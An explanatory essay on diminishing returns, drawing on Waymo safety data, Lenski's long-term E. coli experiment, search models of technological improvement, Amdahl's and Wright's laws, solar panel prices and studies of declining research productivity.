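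In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body, also found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Austin was an exception, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The cars also drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the results may not apply to other roads.

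Deaths are harder to assess, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it has a lower rate, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, or about 470 million with one. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week by early 2026, so it can collect this evidence within a few years, but only because its cars were already good enough to put on the road.

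### When the driver can leave

A small late improvement can be worth more than a large early one. Suppose engineers reduce a self-driving car's dangerous mistakes from 10,000 per million miles to 100. The car still needs a person ready to take over, so a taxi company still pays a driver for every trip. If the engineers then reduce the mistakes from 100 to 1, they remove only 99, compared with 9,900 before, but the company may now be able to run the car without a driver.

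How reliable software must be before people can use it depends on how much harm a mistake does and whether someone can catch it in time. A program that suggests the next word in a message can be wrong often and still be useful, because the writer can ignore a bad suggestion. An aircraft's flight controls have to be almost perfect before anyone can use them. Long tasks also require higher reliability, which matters for language models that have to get many steps right in a row.

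Once Waymo's cars passed the threshold of being safe enough to run without a driver, the company could expand by adding more of them. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek, even though its advantage over human drivers in injury crashes was no larger in the 2025 figures than in the 2023 figures.

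## Bacteria that keep improving by smaller steps

Bacteria in a laboratory flask also improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly, although nobody designs their improvements. This makes them a useful check on the other cases. Drug research became more expensive partly because the rules changed, and chip companies spent some of their research money on other things, but neither explanation can apply to bacteria.

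The biologist Richard Lenski started the longest experiment of this kind on 24 February 1988, according to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*. He filled 12 flasks with the same strain of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Every day, someone in the laboratory moves 1% of each population into a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply until they run out of glucose, the sugar they live on. Growing back from 1% takes about 6.6 doublings (2^6.6 ≈ 100), so each population goes through roughly 2,400 generations a year.

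Random copying errors, or mutations, change the DNA of a few cells. Most mutations do nothing or cause harm, but occasionally one helps a cell grow faster, and that cell's descendants take over more of the flask. The early changes were similar in all 12 populations. *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (Mauger, 2025) reports that the cells grew larger and began multiplying as soon as they reached fresh food, while their ancestor needed about an hour to start.

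The input for the bacteria is generations, which pass at a steady rate, so a chart of their progress over time shows diminishing returns directly, unlike a chart for chips or weather forecasting.

### Competing with an ancestor

The laboratory freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations. The cells survive, so researchers can thaw bacteria from 1988 and make them compete with their descendants.

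To measure fitness, researchers mix the evolved bacteria with their ancestor in one flask and count each type before and after they grow. A harmless genetic marker turns one type's colonies red and the other's white. Fitness is the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of the ancestor. If the evolved bacteria double 17 times while the ancestor doubles 10 times, their fitness is 1.7.

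In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two formulas for how fitness had changed over 50,000 generations. One was a hyperbola, which levels off at a ceiling, and the other was a power law, which has no ceiling. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the fitted versions, where w is fitness and t is the number of generations:

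w = 1 + 0.7007 × t / (t + 4,431)

w = (1 + 0.00515t)^0.095

The first formula can never exceed 1.7007. The table shows the value each formula gives. The last column is the power law's average gain since the row above, as a percentage of the ancestor's growth rate.

| Generations | Fitness, hyperbola | Fitness, power law | Gain per 1,000 generations, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
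| 2,000 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 2.5% |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 | 1.0% |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 | 0.5% |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 | 0.06% |

The hyperbola and the power law are never more than about 0.07 apart over the first 60,000 generations. Both match the measurements closely, with correlations of 0.969 for the hyperbola and 0.986 for the power law, but a standard statistical comparison strongly favoured the power law.

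A better test of a formula is whether it predicts measurements it wasn't fitted to. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski refitted both formulas to only the first 20,000 generations. The power law accurately predicted improvement over the next 30,000, while the hyperbola consistently predicted too little, according to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *What We've Learned about Evolution from the LTEE*.

### Ten thousand generations later

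Lenski and colleagues then tested both formulas on new data from generation 60,000. Because the expected gains were small, they ran more than 1,100 competitions. They used a strain from generation 40,000 as the opponent, because closely matched bacteria can compete for longer and small differences are easier to measure. They left out three populations that no longer suited the test, including one that had evolved to eat something else.

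Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbola predicted a 1.3% rise in fitness and the power law predicted 3.9%. Fitness actually rose 5.1%, and all nine populations improved in both halves of the period. Both curves underestimated the rise, but the power law was much closer.

The improvement also didn't visibly slow. Fitness rose 2.4% in the first 10,000 of these generations and 2.7% in the next 10,000. The power law predicted a slowdown of only 0.4 percentage points, which is too small to detect with nine populations.

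These results are strong evidence against a ceiling near 1.7, but a much higher ceiling could still exist. The power law has to fail eventually because no bacterium can divide infinitely fast, though that could take a very long time. Lenski and colleagues found that even after millions of generations, the power law predicts only growth rates that some bacteria already reach in ideal conditions.

The experiment is still running. In 2022 Lenski handed it over to his former colleague Jeffrey Barrick, who took it to Texas and later brought it back to Michigan State University. Barrick (2025), in *Return of the coli*, reports that it restarted there on 10 September 2025 at generation 82,000, and that the laboratory froze samples at generation 82,500 that November. When the bacteria reached generation 80,000 in 2024, he listed which population was fittest as a question for future research. The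 power law would put their average fitness at that generation at about 1.77.

### Why each mutation helps less

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski explained the power law with two processes. The first is competition between helpful mutations, which biologists call clonal interference. The bacteria in these flasks don't exchange genes, so two helpful mutations in different cells can't combine. Instead, the cells' descendants compete, and those with the more beneficial mutation usually replace the others. Many helpful mutations are lost this way, although in some flasks competing lineages have coexisted for thousands of generations.

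The second process is diminishing-returns epistasis, in which the same mutation tends to help less in a fitter organism. Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on the organism's other mutations. In 2011 Aisha Khan and colleagues tested this by combining the first five mutations that had spread through one of the populations. The benefits generally shrank as the bacteria became fitter, though one of the five went against the pattern.

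The chemistry inside a cell can produce this effect. Suppose a cell needs two enzymes in sequence to process its food. As Jaeger, Fitzgerald and Harms (2026) describe in *Epistasis*, a mutation that speeds up the slower enzyme helps a lot until the other becomes the bottleneck. Liebig's crops behaved similarly when a second nutrient ran short.

The power law follows in a few steps. Let s be the average advantage of a mutation that takes over the flask, and suppose that s shrinks in proportion to w^(−g) as fitness rises. The number g measures how strongly returns diminish. A mutation with half the advantage also takes about twice as long to take over. Halving s therefore makes each step half as large and twice as slow, so the rate of improvement falls to a quarter. In general it is proportional to s², which gives

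(1/w) × dw/dt = c × w^(−2g)

where c is a constant. It follows that w^(2g) grows in a straight line over time:

w^(2g) = 1 + bt, so w = (1 + bt)^(1/(2g))

The size of the population, its mutation rate and the competition between mutations affect b, while g alone sets the exponent.

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski estimated g at 6.0, which makes the exponent 1/12, or about 0.083. This is close to the 0.095 in the fitted curve, which also covers populations that had begun to mutate much faster. With g at 6, a 10% rise in fitness cuts the average advantage of the next winning mutation to 56% of what it was (1.1^−6 ≈ 0.56), and the rate of improvement to 32%. After the early generations, doubling fitness requires multiplying the number of generations by 2^12, or about 4,100.

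### A hundred times the mutations

The model also predicted that populations with a higher mutation rate would improve faster. Three of the nine populations in the later test had lost some of their ability to repair DNA and mutated about 100 times as fast as the others. These three were the fittest at generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000.

However, fitness typically varied by only about 5% across all nine populations, so a hundredfold increase in mutations had raised it by only several percent. Faster mutation also brings more harmful changes, and extra helpful mutations often compete with each other.

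Another population, Ara+1, also fits the model badly. It had the lowest fitness of the nine, so it should have had the most room to improve, but its fitness rose only 2.5% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, less than any other population's. It also had an unusual number of mutations caused by a piece of DNA that copies itself into new places, often breaking genes. Lenski and colleagues suspect that these mutations left it with fewer ways to improve, but they haven't shown this. Either way, g can't be the same for every population.

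### The same curve from different causes

*The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (Good and Desai, 2014) compared three explanations for why improvement slows. All three could reproduce the fitness curve, so the curve is little help in choosing between them.

In one model, mutations don't affect each other, but the supply of helpful ones is limited. The most helpful mutations spread first, leaving the bacteria with minor ones, just as testers find the most frequent software faults first. Fitness has a ceiling in this model, but the model still matches 50,000 generations of data if the ceiling is far above the bacteria's current fitness.

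Another model, at the opposite extreme, gives every combination of mutations a random fitness. Helpful mutations then become rarer as fitness rises, because fewer random draws beat the current one, but each stays about as valuable as before. In the third model, which Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski had proposed earlier, helpful mutations bring smaller benefits as fitness rises.

DNA sequences made it easier to tell the models apart. By generation 40,000, a typical cell from the populations with normal mutation rates had about 60 mutations. Good and Desai estimated that fewer than 30 were neutral changes that had spread by chance, so most were probably helpful. About half of all the mutations had appeared after generation 10,000, when fitness was rising much more slowly.

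The random model predicts far fewer late mutations than this, because helpful ones almost stop appearing. The limited-supply model, in its simple form, predicts too many, because it assumes that helpful mutations spread at a constant rate, while the actual rate fell after the first 10,000 generations.

The 2013 model did better, but it came close to the mutation counts only if more than a quarter of all single-letter DNA changes raised fitness by over 1%, which is far too many to be realistic. Good and Desai could make the model plausible by capping the benefit of any one mutation, but it still predicted too few mutations early on and too many later.

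The data also fit a history with two phases, in which returns diminish sharply at first and then stop diminishing, so that fitness would rise in a straight line. The similar gains before and after generation 50,000 are consistent with this history, but also with a power law, under which the gains would be shrinking too gradually to notice.

### Down to individual genes

The models so far describe the average effect of mutations without tracking which genes interact. Boffi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *How microscopic epistasis and clonal interference shape the fitness trajectory*, simulated the interactions directly in artificial bacteria with 1,000 genes. Each gene interacted with about 5% of the others, chosen at random. Stronger interactions made improvement slow down more. Each successful mutation brought less progress and made more new beneficial mutations possible, so the bacteria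 needed more mutations to reach a peak.

But even with competition between mutations, random pairs of interacting genes couldn't produce a curve as flat as the real one. Boffi and colleagues suggest that the interactions in real bacteria may have more structure.

*Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy, 2026) proposes one such structure. In its model, different mutations improve different functions of the cell. Natural selection first favours the function where a mutation helps most, while the others may stall. As that function nears its best possible state, mutations in the others become equally valuable, and all of them then improve together. Kim and colleagues found signs of these two phases in DNA from Lenski's experiment, with the change between generations 15,000 and 20,000. This supports the idea that the causes of improvement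 changed partway through, even though one smooth formula fits the whole fitness curve.

### Fitness per day or per generation

The shape of the curve can also depend on how fitness is measured. Lenski's measure divides the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the ancestor's, but researchers could instead subtract the ancestor's doublings per day from those of the evolved bacteria.

Suppose one evolved strain doubles 8 times in a day while the ancestor doubles 5 times. A second strain doubles 7 times, but wastes so much glucose that the ancestor doubles only 4 times. Both strains end the day 3 doublings ahead of the ancestor, but by Lenski's measure the first has a fitness of 1.6 and the second 1.75.

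In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) simulated bacteria that stopped getting faster but kept becoming more wasteful. Their fitness per day levelled off, while their fitness per generation continued to rise. The choice of measure also changed which mutations seemed to interact. When two mutations each shortened the delay before growth, their effects on fitness per day added up, but they appeared to strengthen each other when fitness was measured per generation.

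This could have undermined the evidence against a ceiling, so Fink and Manhart recalculated the results of Lenski's experiment both ways. The long-term trend was the same, but the ranking of the 12 populations differed at almost every time point, including which one was fittest overall. Comparisons between populations are therefore less reliable than the average curve.

*Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) reports that the advantage of mutants derived from Lenski's original strain depends on how common they are. Researchers usually start these competitions with about equal numbers of each type, but a new mutation starts in a single cell among millions. Its measured benefit may therefore differ from the benefit it had when it first appeared.

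### A new food

The fitness curve also leaves out the largest single change in the experiment. The flasks contain citrate, a chemical that helps the bacteria take up iron but that *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask began to eat it. The flask held far more citrate than glucose, and the population grew enough to turn it visibly cloudy. According to Mauger, the bacteria at first used their new food inefficiently, which left plenty for later mutations to improve.

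None of the other 11 populations has evolved to eat citrate. Lenski's group excluded the citrate-eaters from the fitness measurements because the standard test no longer worked on them. The power law therefore describes bacteria that kept getting better at living on the same food.

Bacteria can improve quickly again when their environment changes. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* (2026) reports that bacteria in a new environment, where nitrogen was scarce, became 56% fitter in 1,000 generations. Bacteria kept in the conditions of Lenski's experiment showed no significant gain over the same number of generations. Lenski's original populations had needed at least 20,000 generations to improve by a similar amount.

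## Why improvement slows in systems with many parts

Simple mathematical models can produce this kind of slowing with very few assumptions about the system. In the simplest model, the system has a single part, and someone tries random changes to it.

### Searching at random

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, explained falling factory costs as the result of a random search through a fixed set of possibilities. Suppose a factory could carry out one step of its work in many different ways, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The step costs 1 at the start. Each attempt picks another way at random, and the factory adopts it if it is cheaper. After t attempts, the expected cost is

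c(t) = 1/(1 + t)

This is because t random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into t + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the cheapest way found so far is the point at the end of the first gap.

The first attempt lowers the expected cost by 0.5, and the hundredth by about 0.0001. When the cost is c, a random attempt succeeds with probability c, and a success halves the cost on average. At a cost of 0.5, half of attempts succeed, and each success saves about 0.25. At a cost of 0.01, one attempt in 100 succeeds and saves about 0.005. Halving the cost makes successes half as large and half as frequent, which cuts the rate of improvement to a quarter. On average, the factory adopts about seven improvements in its first 1,000 attempts and about seven more in the next 999,000.

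In Muth's theory, improvement eventually stops because the set of possibilities is fixed. For example, if the cheapest possible method cost 0.2, the expected cost would be 0.2 + 0.8/(1 + t), which never falls below 0.2.

Very cheap methods may also be rarer than an even spread implies. Suppose the share of methods that cost less than c is c^γ, where γ = 1 gives an even spread. If γ is 3, better methods become eight times as rare each time the cost halves, and the cost falls roughly as t^(−1/3) instead of 1/t.

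### Parts that affect each other

Most technologies have many parts, and changing one often affects others. A factory that replaces its forklifts with a conveyor belt may also need different boxes and a different floor plan. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, extended Muth's search to designs like this. Each part has its own cost and affects d parts, counting itself. An attempt at improvement has four steps:

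1. Pick a part at random.
2. Draw new random costs for all d parts that it affects.
3. Add up these new costs.
4. Keep all the changes if the total is lower than before, and otherwise discard all of them.

When parts are linked, engineers can't keep the good changes and discard the bad ones, so several changes have to turn out well together. Suppose the linked parts cost 0.5 in total, and each part's new cost is a random number between 0 and 1. The chance that the new total is below 0.5 is 1 in 2 with one part, 1 in 8 with two linked parts and 1 in 48 with three. Once the total is down to 0.25, the chances of lowering it again are 1 in 4, 1 in 32 and 1 in 384. Halving the total cost therefore divides the chance of further improvement by 2 with one part, 4 with two and 8 with three.

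In general, halving the cost divides the chance of success by 2^(γd), while each success still removes a similar fraction of the cost. This gives

dc/dt = −K × c^(γd + 1)

where K is a constant. It follows that c^(−γd) grows in a straight line, so

c = c₀ × (1 + t/t₀)^(−1/(γd))

where c₀ is the starting cost and t₀ is roughly the number of attempts before the power law sets in. A design with more parts has a larger t₀ and so a longer slow start, but the number of parts doesn't change the exponent.

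The table shows what happens once the power law has set in.

| γd | Exponent | Cost after twice as many attempts | Cost after 1,000 times as many | Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 2 times |
| 3 | 1/3 | 79% | 10% | 8 times |
| 10 | 1/10 | 93% | 50% | 1,024 times |

McNerney and colleagues note that real technologies typically see costs fall to about 80% of their previous level with each doubling, which would fit a γd of about 3. At a γd of 10, progress has nearly stopped for practical purposes, although the design's cost has no floor and could in principle keep falling forever.

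### One stubborn part

In a real design, some parts affect many others and some affect only a few. Engineers can improve a part by changing it directly or by changing another part that affects it, so a part with many connections isn't always hard to improve. It becomes a bottleneck if every change that could improve it also disturbs many other parts.

Suppose a machine has two parts that cost $50 each, with γ = 1. Engineers can improve the first part by changing two things at once, but improving the second means changing four. The exponent is therefore 1/2 for the first part and 1/4 for the second. After 10,000 times as many attempts, the first part costs $0.50 and the second costs $5. The second part now makes up 91% of the total cost, so from then on the total falls about as slowly as the cost of that part.

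Progress also becomes erratic, because successful changes to the slowest part to improve are rare but can be large. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-part design with one such part, and its total cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The cost of another design, with four equally slow parts, fell much more smoothly because their fluctuations averaged out. A long standstill is therefore weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit, especially if most of its cost is in one part.

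### A part that never improves

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described a stricter limit. Some steps in a program have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so adding processors doesn't speed them up. If extra processors make a share p of the work s times faster, the whole program runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law. Take a job that lasts 100 minutes, of which 90 can be shared among processors.

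| Speed-up of the 90-minute part | Total time (minutes) | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55 | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 19 | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 10.09 | 9.9 times |

If one part of a 100-minute job takes 90 minutes, speeding up that part alone can never make the whole job more than ten times faster, because the other ten minutes remain. Once the part runs 100 times faster, it takes only 54 seconds, so speeding it up further can save no more than that. Doubling the speed of the other work would save five minutes. Drug companies had a similar problem when they screened compounds much faster but used tests that still predicted patients' responses badly.

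The limit is less severe if people use the extra power for larger jobs, as John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories pointed out in 1988. A weather centre with 100 times as many processors would probably run a finer grid instead of finishing the old forecast sooner. If the larger job has 9,000 minutes of work that can be shared and still only 10 minutes that can't, 100 processors finish it in 100 minutes, about 90 times faster than one processor would.

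### A thousand times as many solar panels

To test such models on real technologies, researchers need to know how much effort went into them. Nobody counts attempted improvements, so researchers usually count the units produced so far. A plot of cost or quality against cumulative production, or some other measure of effort, is called a performance curve. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright published one for aircraft, and proposed that cost falls as a power law of cumulative production:

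c = a × x^(−b)

Here x is the number of units produced so far and a is the cost of the first one. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b).

Solar panel prices have followed this law fairly well for half a century. According to ITRPV (2026), an industry roadmap, the inflation-adjusted price fell by 26% per doubling of cumulative shipments between 1976 and 2025, which makes b about 0.43. Companies had shipped 3.1 gigawatts (GW) of panels by the end of 2003, so the next 26% cut took another 3.1 GW. By the end of 2025 they had shipped 3,178 GW, so the next 26% cut will take another 3,178 GW. That cut will save only about 2 cents per watt, because panels now cost about 9 cents per watt.

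Prices fell quickly anyway because production grew so fast. Cumulative installations increased by about 27% a year between 2014 and 2024, according to Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report*. If x grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law becomes

c = c₀ × e^(−bgt)

which is an exponential fall in cost over time. Growth of 27% a year makes g about 0.24, so bg is about 0.10 and the price falls by about 10% a year. At that rate cumulative production doubles every 2.9 years.

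The next table compares this with a future in which companies ship 706 GW every year, as they did in 2025.

| Next doublings | Extra panels (GW) | Price afterwards (per watt) | Time at 27% growth | Time at 706 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,178 | $0.067 | 2.9 years | 4.5 years |
| Second | 6,356 | $0.049 | 2.9 years | 9 years |
| Third | 12,712 | $0.036 | 2.9 years | 18 years |

Progress is steady in the first future and slows sharply in the second.

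The solar industry may now be closer to the second. Shipments barely grew in 2025, from 703 to 706 GW. BloombergNEF expects the world to install 556 GW in 2026, down from 655 GW in 2025 (Joule Post, *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters*, 2026). China has replaced guaranteed payments with auctions, and some provinces have so much solar power that midday electricity prices have collapsed. GlobalData expects growth to return from 2027 (Power Technology, *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time*, 2026).

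*IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects 3.6 TW of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031, or about 600 GW a year. This would slightly more than double the 2,844 GW installed by the end of 2025. If Wright's law holds, the price will fall by about 30% over those six years, or 6% a year instead of 10%.

### Prices, costs and silver

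The 26% comes from prices, which don't always follow costs. From 2006 to 2025, the ITRPV figure is 40.8% per doubling. That period began during a shortage of purified silicon, which had pushed prices up, and ended with a glut that made production unprofitable for many leading Chinese manufacturers, according to PV Tech. Both the shortage and the glut would make prices fall faster than costs over the period. The longer period is probably a better guide, though a few more years of data could easily change the 26% figure by a percentage point.

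Silver shows how a bottleneck could interrupt the trend. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) puts the silver in the most common type of cell at about 10 milligrams per watt, which cost about 2.5 cents at June 2026 prices. A panel sells for about 9 cents per watt. If silver stayed at 2.5 cents and the cost of everything else halved, the panel would still cost 5.75 cents per watt. At the 3.6 cents per watt in the last row of the table, only about 1 cent would be left for silicon, glass, labour and all other costs.

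Manufacturers are therefore trying to use less silver. The roadmap projects that the amount per watt will fall by more than a third within ten years, and some companies are replacing silver with copper. Amdahl's law assumes a part that nobody can improve, but people have more reason to improve a part as its share of the cost grows.

### Production or time

A good fit to Wright's law doesn't prove that producing more panels lowers their cost. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, by fitting each formula to data up to some past year and checking how well it predicted later costs. Wright's law did best, but a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production, did almost as well.

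Production of nearly all these technologies had grown roughly exponentially. Devendra Sahal had shown earlier that such growth makes the two laws almost impossible to tell apart. The fall in cost could come from experience in the factory, larger factories or research that would have happened anyway. Cheaper panels also sell better, so the falling price causes some of the growth in production. *Electricity in international comparison*, discussed below, describes this as a feedback loop that early subsidies can start.

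A few years of flat production would be a much better test. Nagy and colleagues had hardly any cases in which annual production fell significantly. With flat production, the fall in solar prices should slow to about 6% a year under Wright's law but stay near 10% under the general version of Moore's law. That difference is small enough that another glut or shortage could hide it for some time.

### Evidence for the linked-parts model

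The model of McNerney and colleagues and Muth's simpler one both explain why so many performance curves look like power laws. The McNerney model also predicts that technologies with more closely linked parts improve more slowly. Engineers already draw up tables showing which parts of a design affect which others, so they can measure d at least roughly, but nobody has a good way to measure γ separately. With solar's exponent of 0.43, γd would be about 2.3, which could mean two or three linked parts or a single part that is hard to improve.

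*Electricity in international comparison* (2025) contrasts solar panels, whose cost fell steeply, with nuclear power, whose cost didn't, and attributes the difference to solar being much simpler. This fits the model, but safety rules for nuclear plants also became stricter, as they did for medicines. Evidence from many technologies is more convincing. In 2017 Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee of MIT counted how often patents used words suggesting that one part of a design was causing trouble for another. Across 27 fields of technology, those whose patents used these words more often tended to improve more slowly. The word count is a crude measure, but the result gives the central claim some support.

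### Better than blind search

The engineers in these models draw new costs at random, learn nothing from past attempts and never change which parts affect which others. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better.

Chips suggest how much better engineers can do when they don't have to search blindly. If performance is one divided by cost, and engineers make attempts in proportion to their research effort, the equation for linked parts is the same as the one Bloom and colleagues used for research productivity, with their β equal to γd. Blind search for a single part with evenly spread costs has a γd of 1. The β for chips was 0.2, while the American economy's was above 3. By the same conversion, β is about 12 for Lenski's bacteria, whose mutations are random. For decades chip engineers didn't have to search blindly, because they knew in advance from Dennard's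 rules that a smaller transistor would work better.

The slowing also depends on the assumption that better designs become rarer as the current one improves. If every attempt had a 10% chance of cutting the cost by 10%, however good the design already was, the cost would keep falling by about 1% per attempt. The models describe how progress slows when improvements become harder to find, but whether that happens has to be checked for each technology.

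Science can also supply new possibilities. In *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976), Evenson and Kislev treated applied research as a search like Muth's, and basic research as changing what that search can find. In their model, with a steady amount of both, technology advances in the long run only as fast as basic knowledge does. Extra applied research brings technology closer to what is already known to be possible, and then its returns diminish.

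Solar cells may soon have new room to improve. A cell that uses only silicon can't turn more than about 29% of sunlight into electricity, and the best common panels already reach about 24%. Tandem cells raise the limit by adding a layer of another material that captures some of the light silicon uses badly. The roadmap puts the start of mass production at around 2027.

### Splitting a design into modules

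Engineers can also raise the exponent by making parts less dependent on each other. Suppose every improvement to a machine requires changing four linked parts, and a redesign reduces this to two. With γ = 1, the exponent rises from 1/4 to 1/2. After 10,000 times as many attempts, the old design costs a tenth of what it did at first, and the new one a hundredth.

Separating the parts usually raises the cost at first, because each part needs standard connections and some spare capacity. If the new design starts out twice as expensive, it matches the old one after 16 times as many attempts (2 × 16^(−1/2) = 16^(−1/4) = 0.5), and after 10,000 times as many it costs a fifth as much. Separating parts that were already improving quickly doesn't change the long-run exponent, so the redesign has to free the worst bottleneck.

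The economist Koen Frenken told MIT News that companies and governments should therefore spend some of their research money on simplifying existing technologies, so people can improve them faster. IBM did something like this with its System/360 computers, announced in 1964. Their processors, disk drives and other equipment connected in standard ways, so engineers could improve one part without redesigning the rest. Other companies were soon selling compatible drives.

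Standard connections can become bottlenecks themselves, as the six-inch mask has for chip makers who want a larger one.

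## How general the pattern is

Models like these could apply to almost anything with many parts, but the five cases differ a lot in how sharply returns fell and why.

| Case | Input | Measure of progress | Shape of the curve | Known ceiling | Main proposed cause | Did progress over time slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Research effort | Transistors per unit of area | Each doubling takes about 15% more research than the last | The size of atoms | Physical limits on voltage and printing | Not until the 2010s |
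| New medicines | R&D spending | New drugs approved | Drugs per billion dollars halved every nine years until 2010, then levelled off | None known | Cheap existing drugs, stricter rules, tests that predict badly | No, approvals stayed level and then rose |
| Weather forecasts | Computing power and observations | Days of useful forecast | Roughly logarithmic | Probably two to three weeks for local weather | Small errors grow exponentially | No, about one extra day per decade |
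| Software faults | Testing time | Failures per hour of use | Power law, with up to ten times fewer failures for ten times the testing | A program with no faults | Testers find frequent faults first | Yes, if testing continues at a steady rate |
| Bacteria | Generations | Growth rate compared with the ancestor's | Power law with an exponent of about 0.1 | None found so far | Mutations help fitter bacteria less | Yes |

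In all five cases, the same additional input produced less improvement later on, by at least one reasonable measure. For chips, this holds if improvement is measured as percentage growth, but not if it is measured in transistors. For software, it holds for the number of faults fixed, but not necessarily for the time between failures.

The strength of the effect varies enormously. Under the simple rule for software, doubling the time between failures takes twice as much testing. Doubling the fitness of Lenski's bacteria takes about 4,100 times as many generations.

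The causes differ too. Software testers and drug companies used up their easiest targets, while forecasters face errors that keep doubling.

Chip companies and weather agencies kept progress steady for decades by multiplying their input, which nobody can do with the bacteria's generations.

These cases are well known partly because their returns fell, so they are a poor sample for judging how common the pattern is.

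### Corn, cotton and cancer

Besides chips, Bloom and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for farming, medicine, companies and the whole American economy. These figures come from the 2017 version of their paper.

| Field | Years | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | Fell 52-fold |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | Fell 12-fold |
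| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6.1-fold | Fell 12-fold |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 10.6-fold | Fell 3.8-fold |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | Fell 5-fold |
| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | Fell 4.8-fold |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | Fell 25-fold |
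| Sales of 469 listed companies | Three decades | 3.8-fold | Fell 9.2-fold |
| American economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | Fell 41-fold |

Cotton is the clearest exception. Its yields were growing nearly three times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, while research on seeds and crop protection together rose only 1.7-fold. But if only seed research is counted, research productivity for cotton fell almost fourfold.

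Crop researchers also work on things that barely affect yields in a normal year, such as drought resistance. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy considers whether a shift toward such work could explain the falling productivity. For corn, the share of research aimed at yields would have had to drop by 83% to 95%, which he finds hard to believe.

Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials for cancer and heart disease. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and then much less productive. Each trial published in 1985 was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and each trial in 2006 with just over one. In some fields, returns may rise before they fall, as Turgot thought they did in farming.

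The cancer figures are rough. They rely on how many patients survive for five years after diagnosis, and earlier diagnosis raises that number even if patients die at the same age. Research productivity fell just 1.2-fold when the input was all publications instead of only trials.

The company figures are even rougher, because sales grow or shrink for many reasons unrelated to research. About 12% of the 469 companies became more productive. Clancy describes studies that found similar declines among companies in Germany and a steeper one in China. Results for Japanese manufacturing industries were mixed. In German information services, productivity growth per researcher was higher in 2006–2015 than in 1996–2005.

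Research productivity across the whole US economy has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, even though Americans created entire industries in that time. Inventing new technologies has therefore not made up for diminishing returns within existing ones. Most of the fall reflects a 23-fold rise in research effort, since economic growth slowed by less than half.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the few researchers who invent new products could still be as productive as before, if all the additional researchers worked on improving existing ones. They think this is unlikely, because companies would have little reason to keep the number of people doing such productive work fixed.

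### More patents, less growth

Bloom and colleagues measured growth and research effort, and inferred that ideas were getting harder to find. Patents give a more direct count of ideas. American inventors received 50% more patents per person in the 2000s than in the 1950s, while productivity grew about half as fast, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Innovation Puzzle* (2024).

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) splits the path from research to growth into two steps. It links census records of American companies to the patents those companies applied for between 1977 and 2016.

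Turning research into patents has not become harder. The number of patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times its initial level. This ratio fell among publicly traded companies, the group Bloom and colleagues studied, but even those companies produced more breakthrough patents per dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

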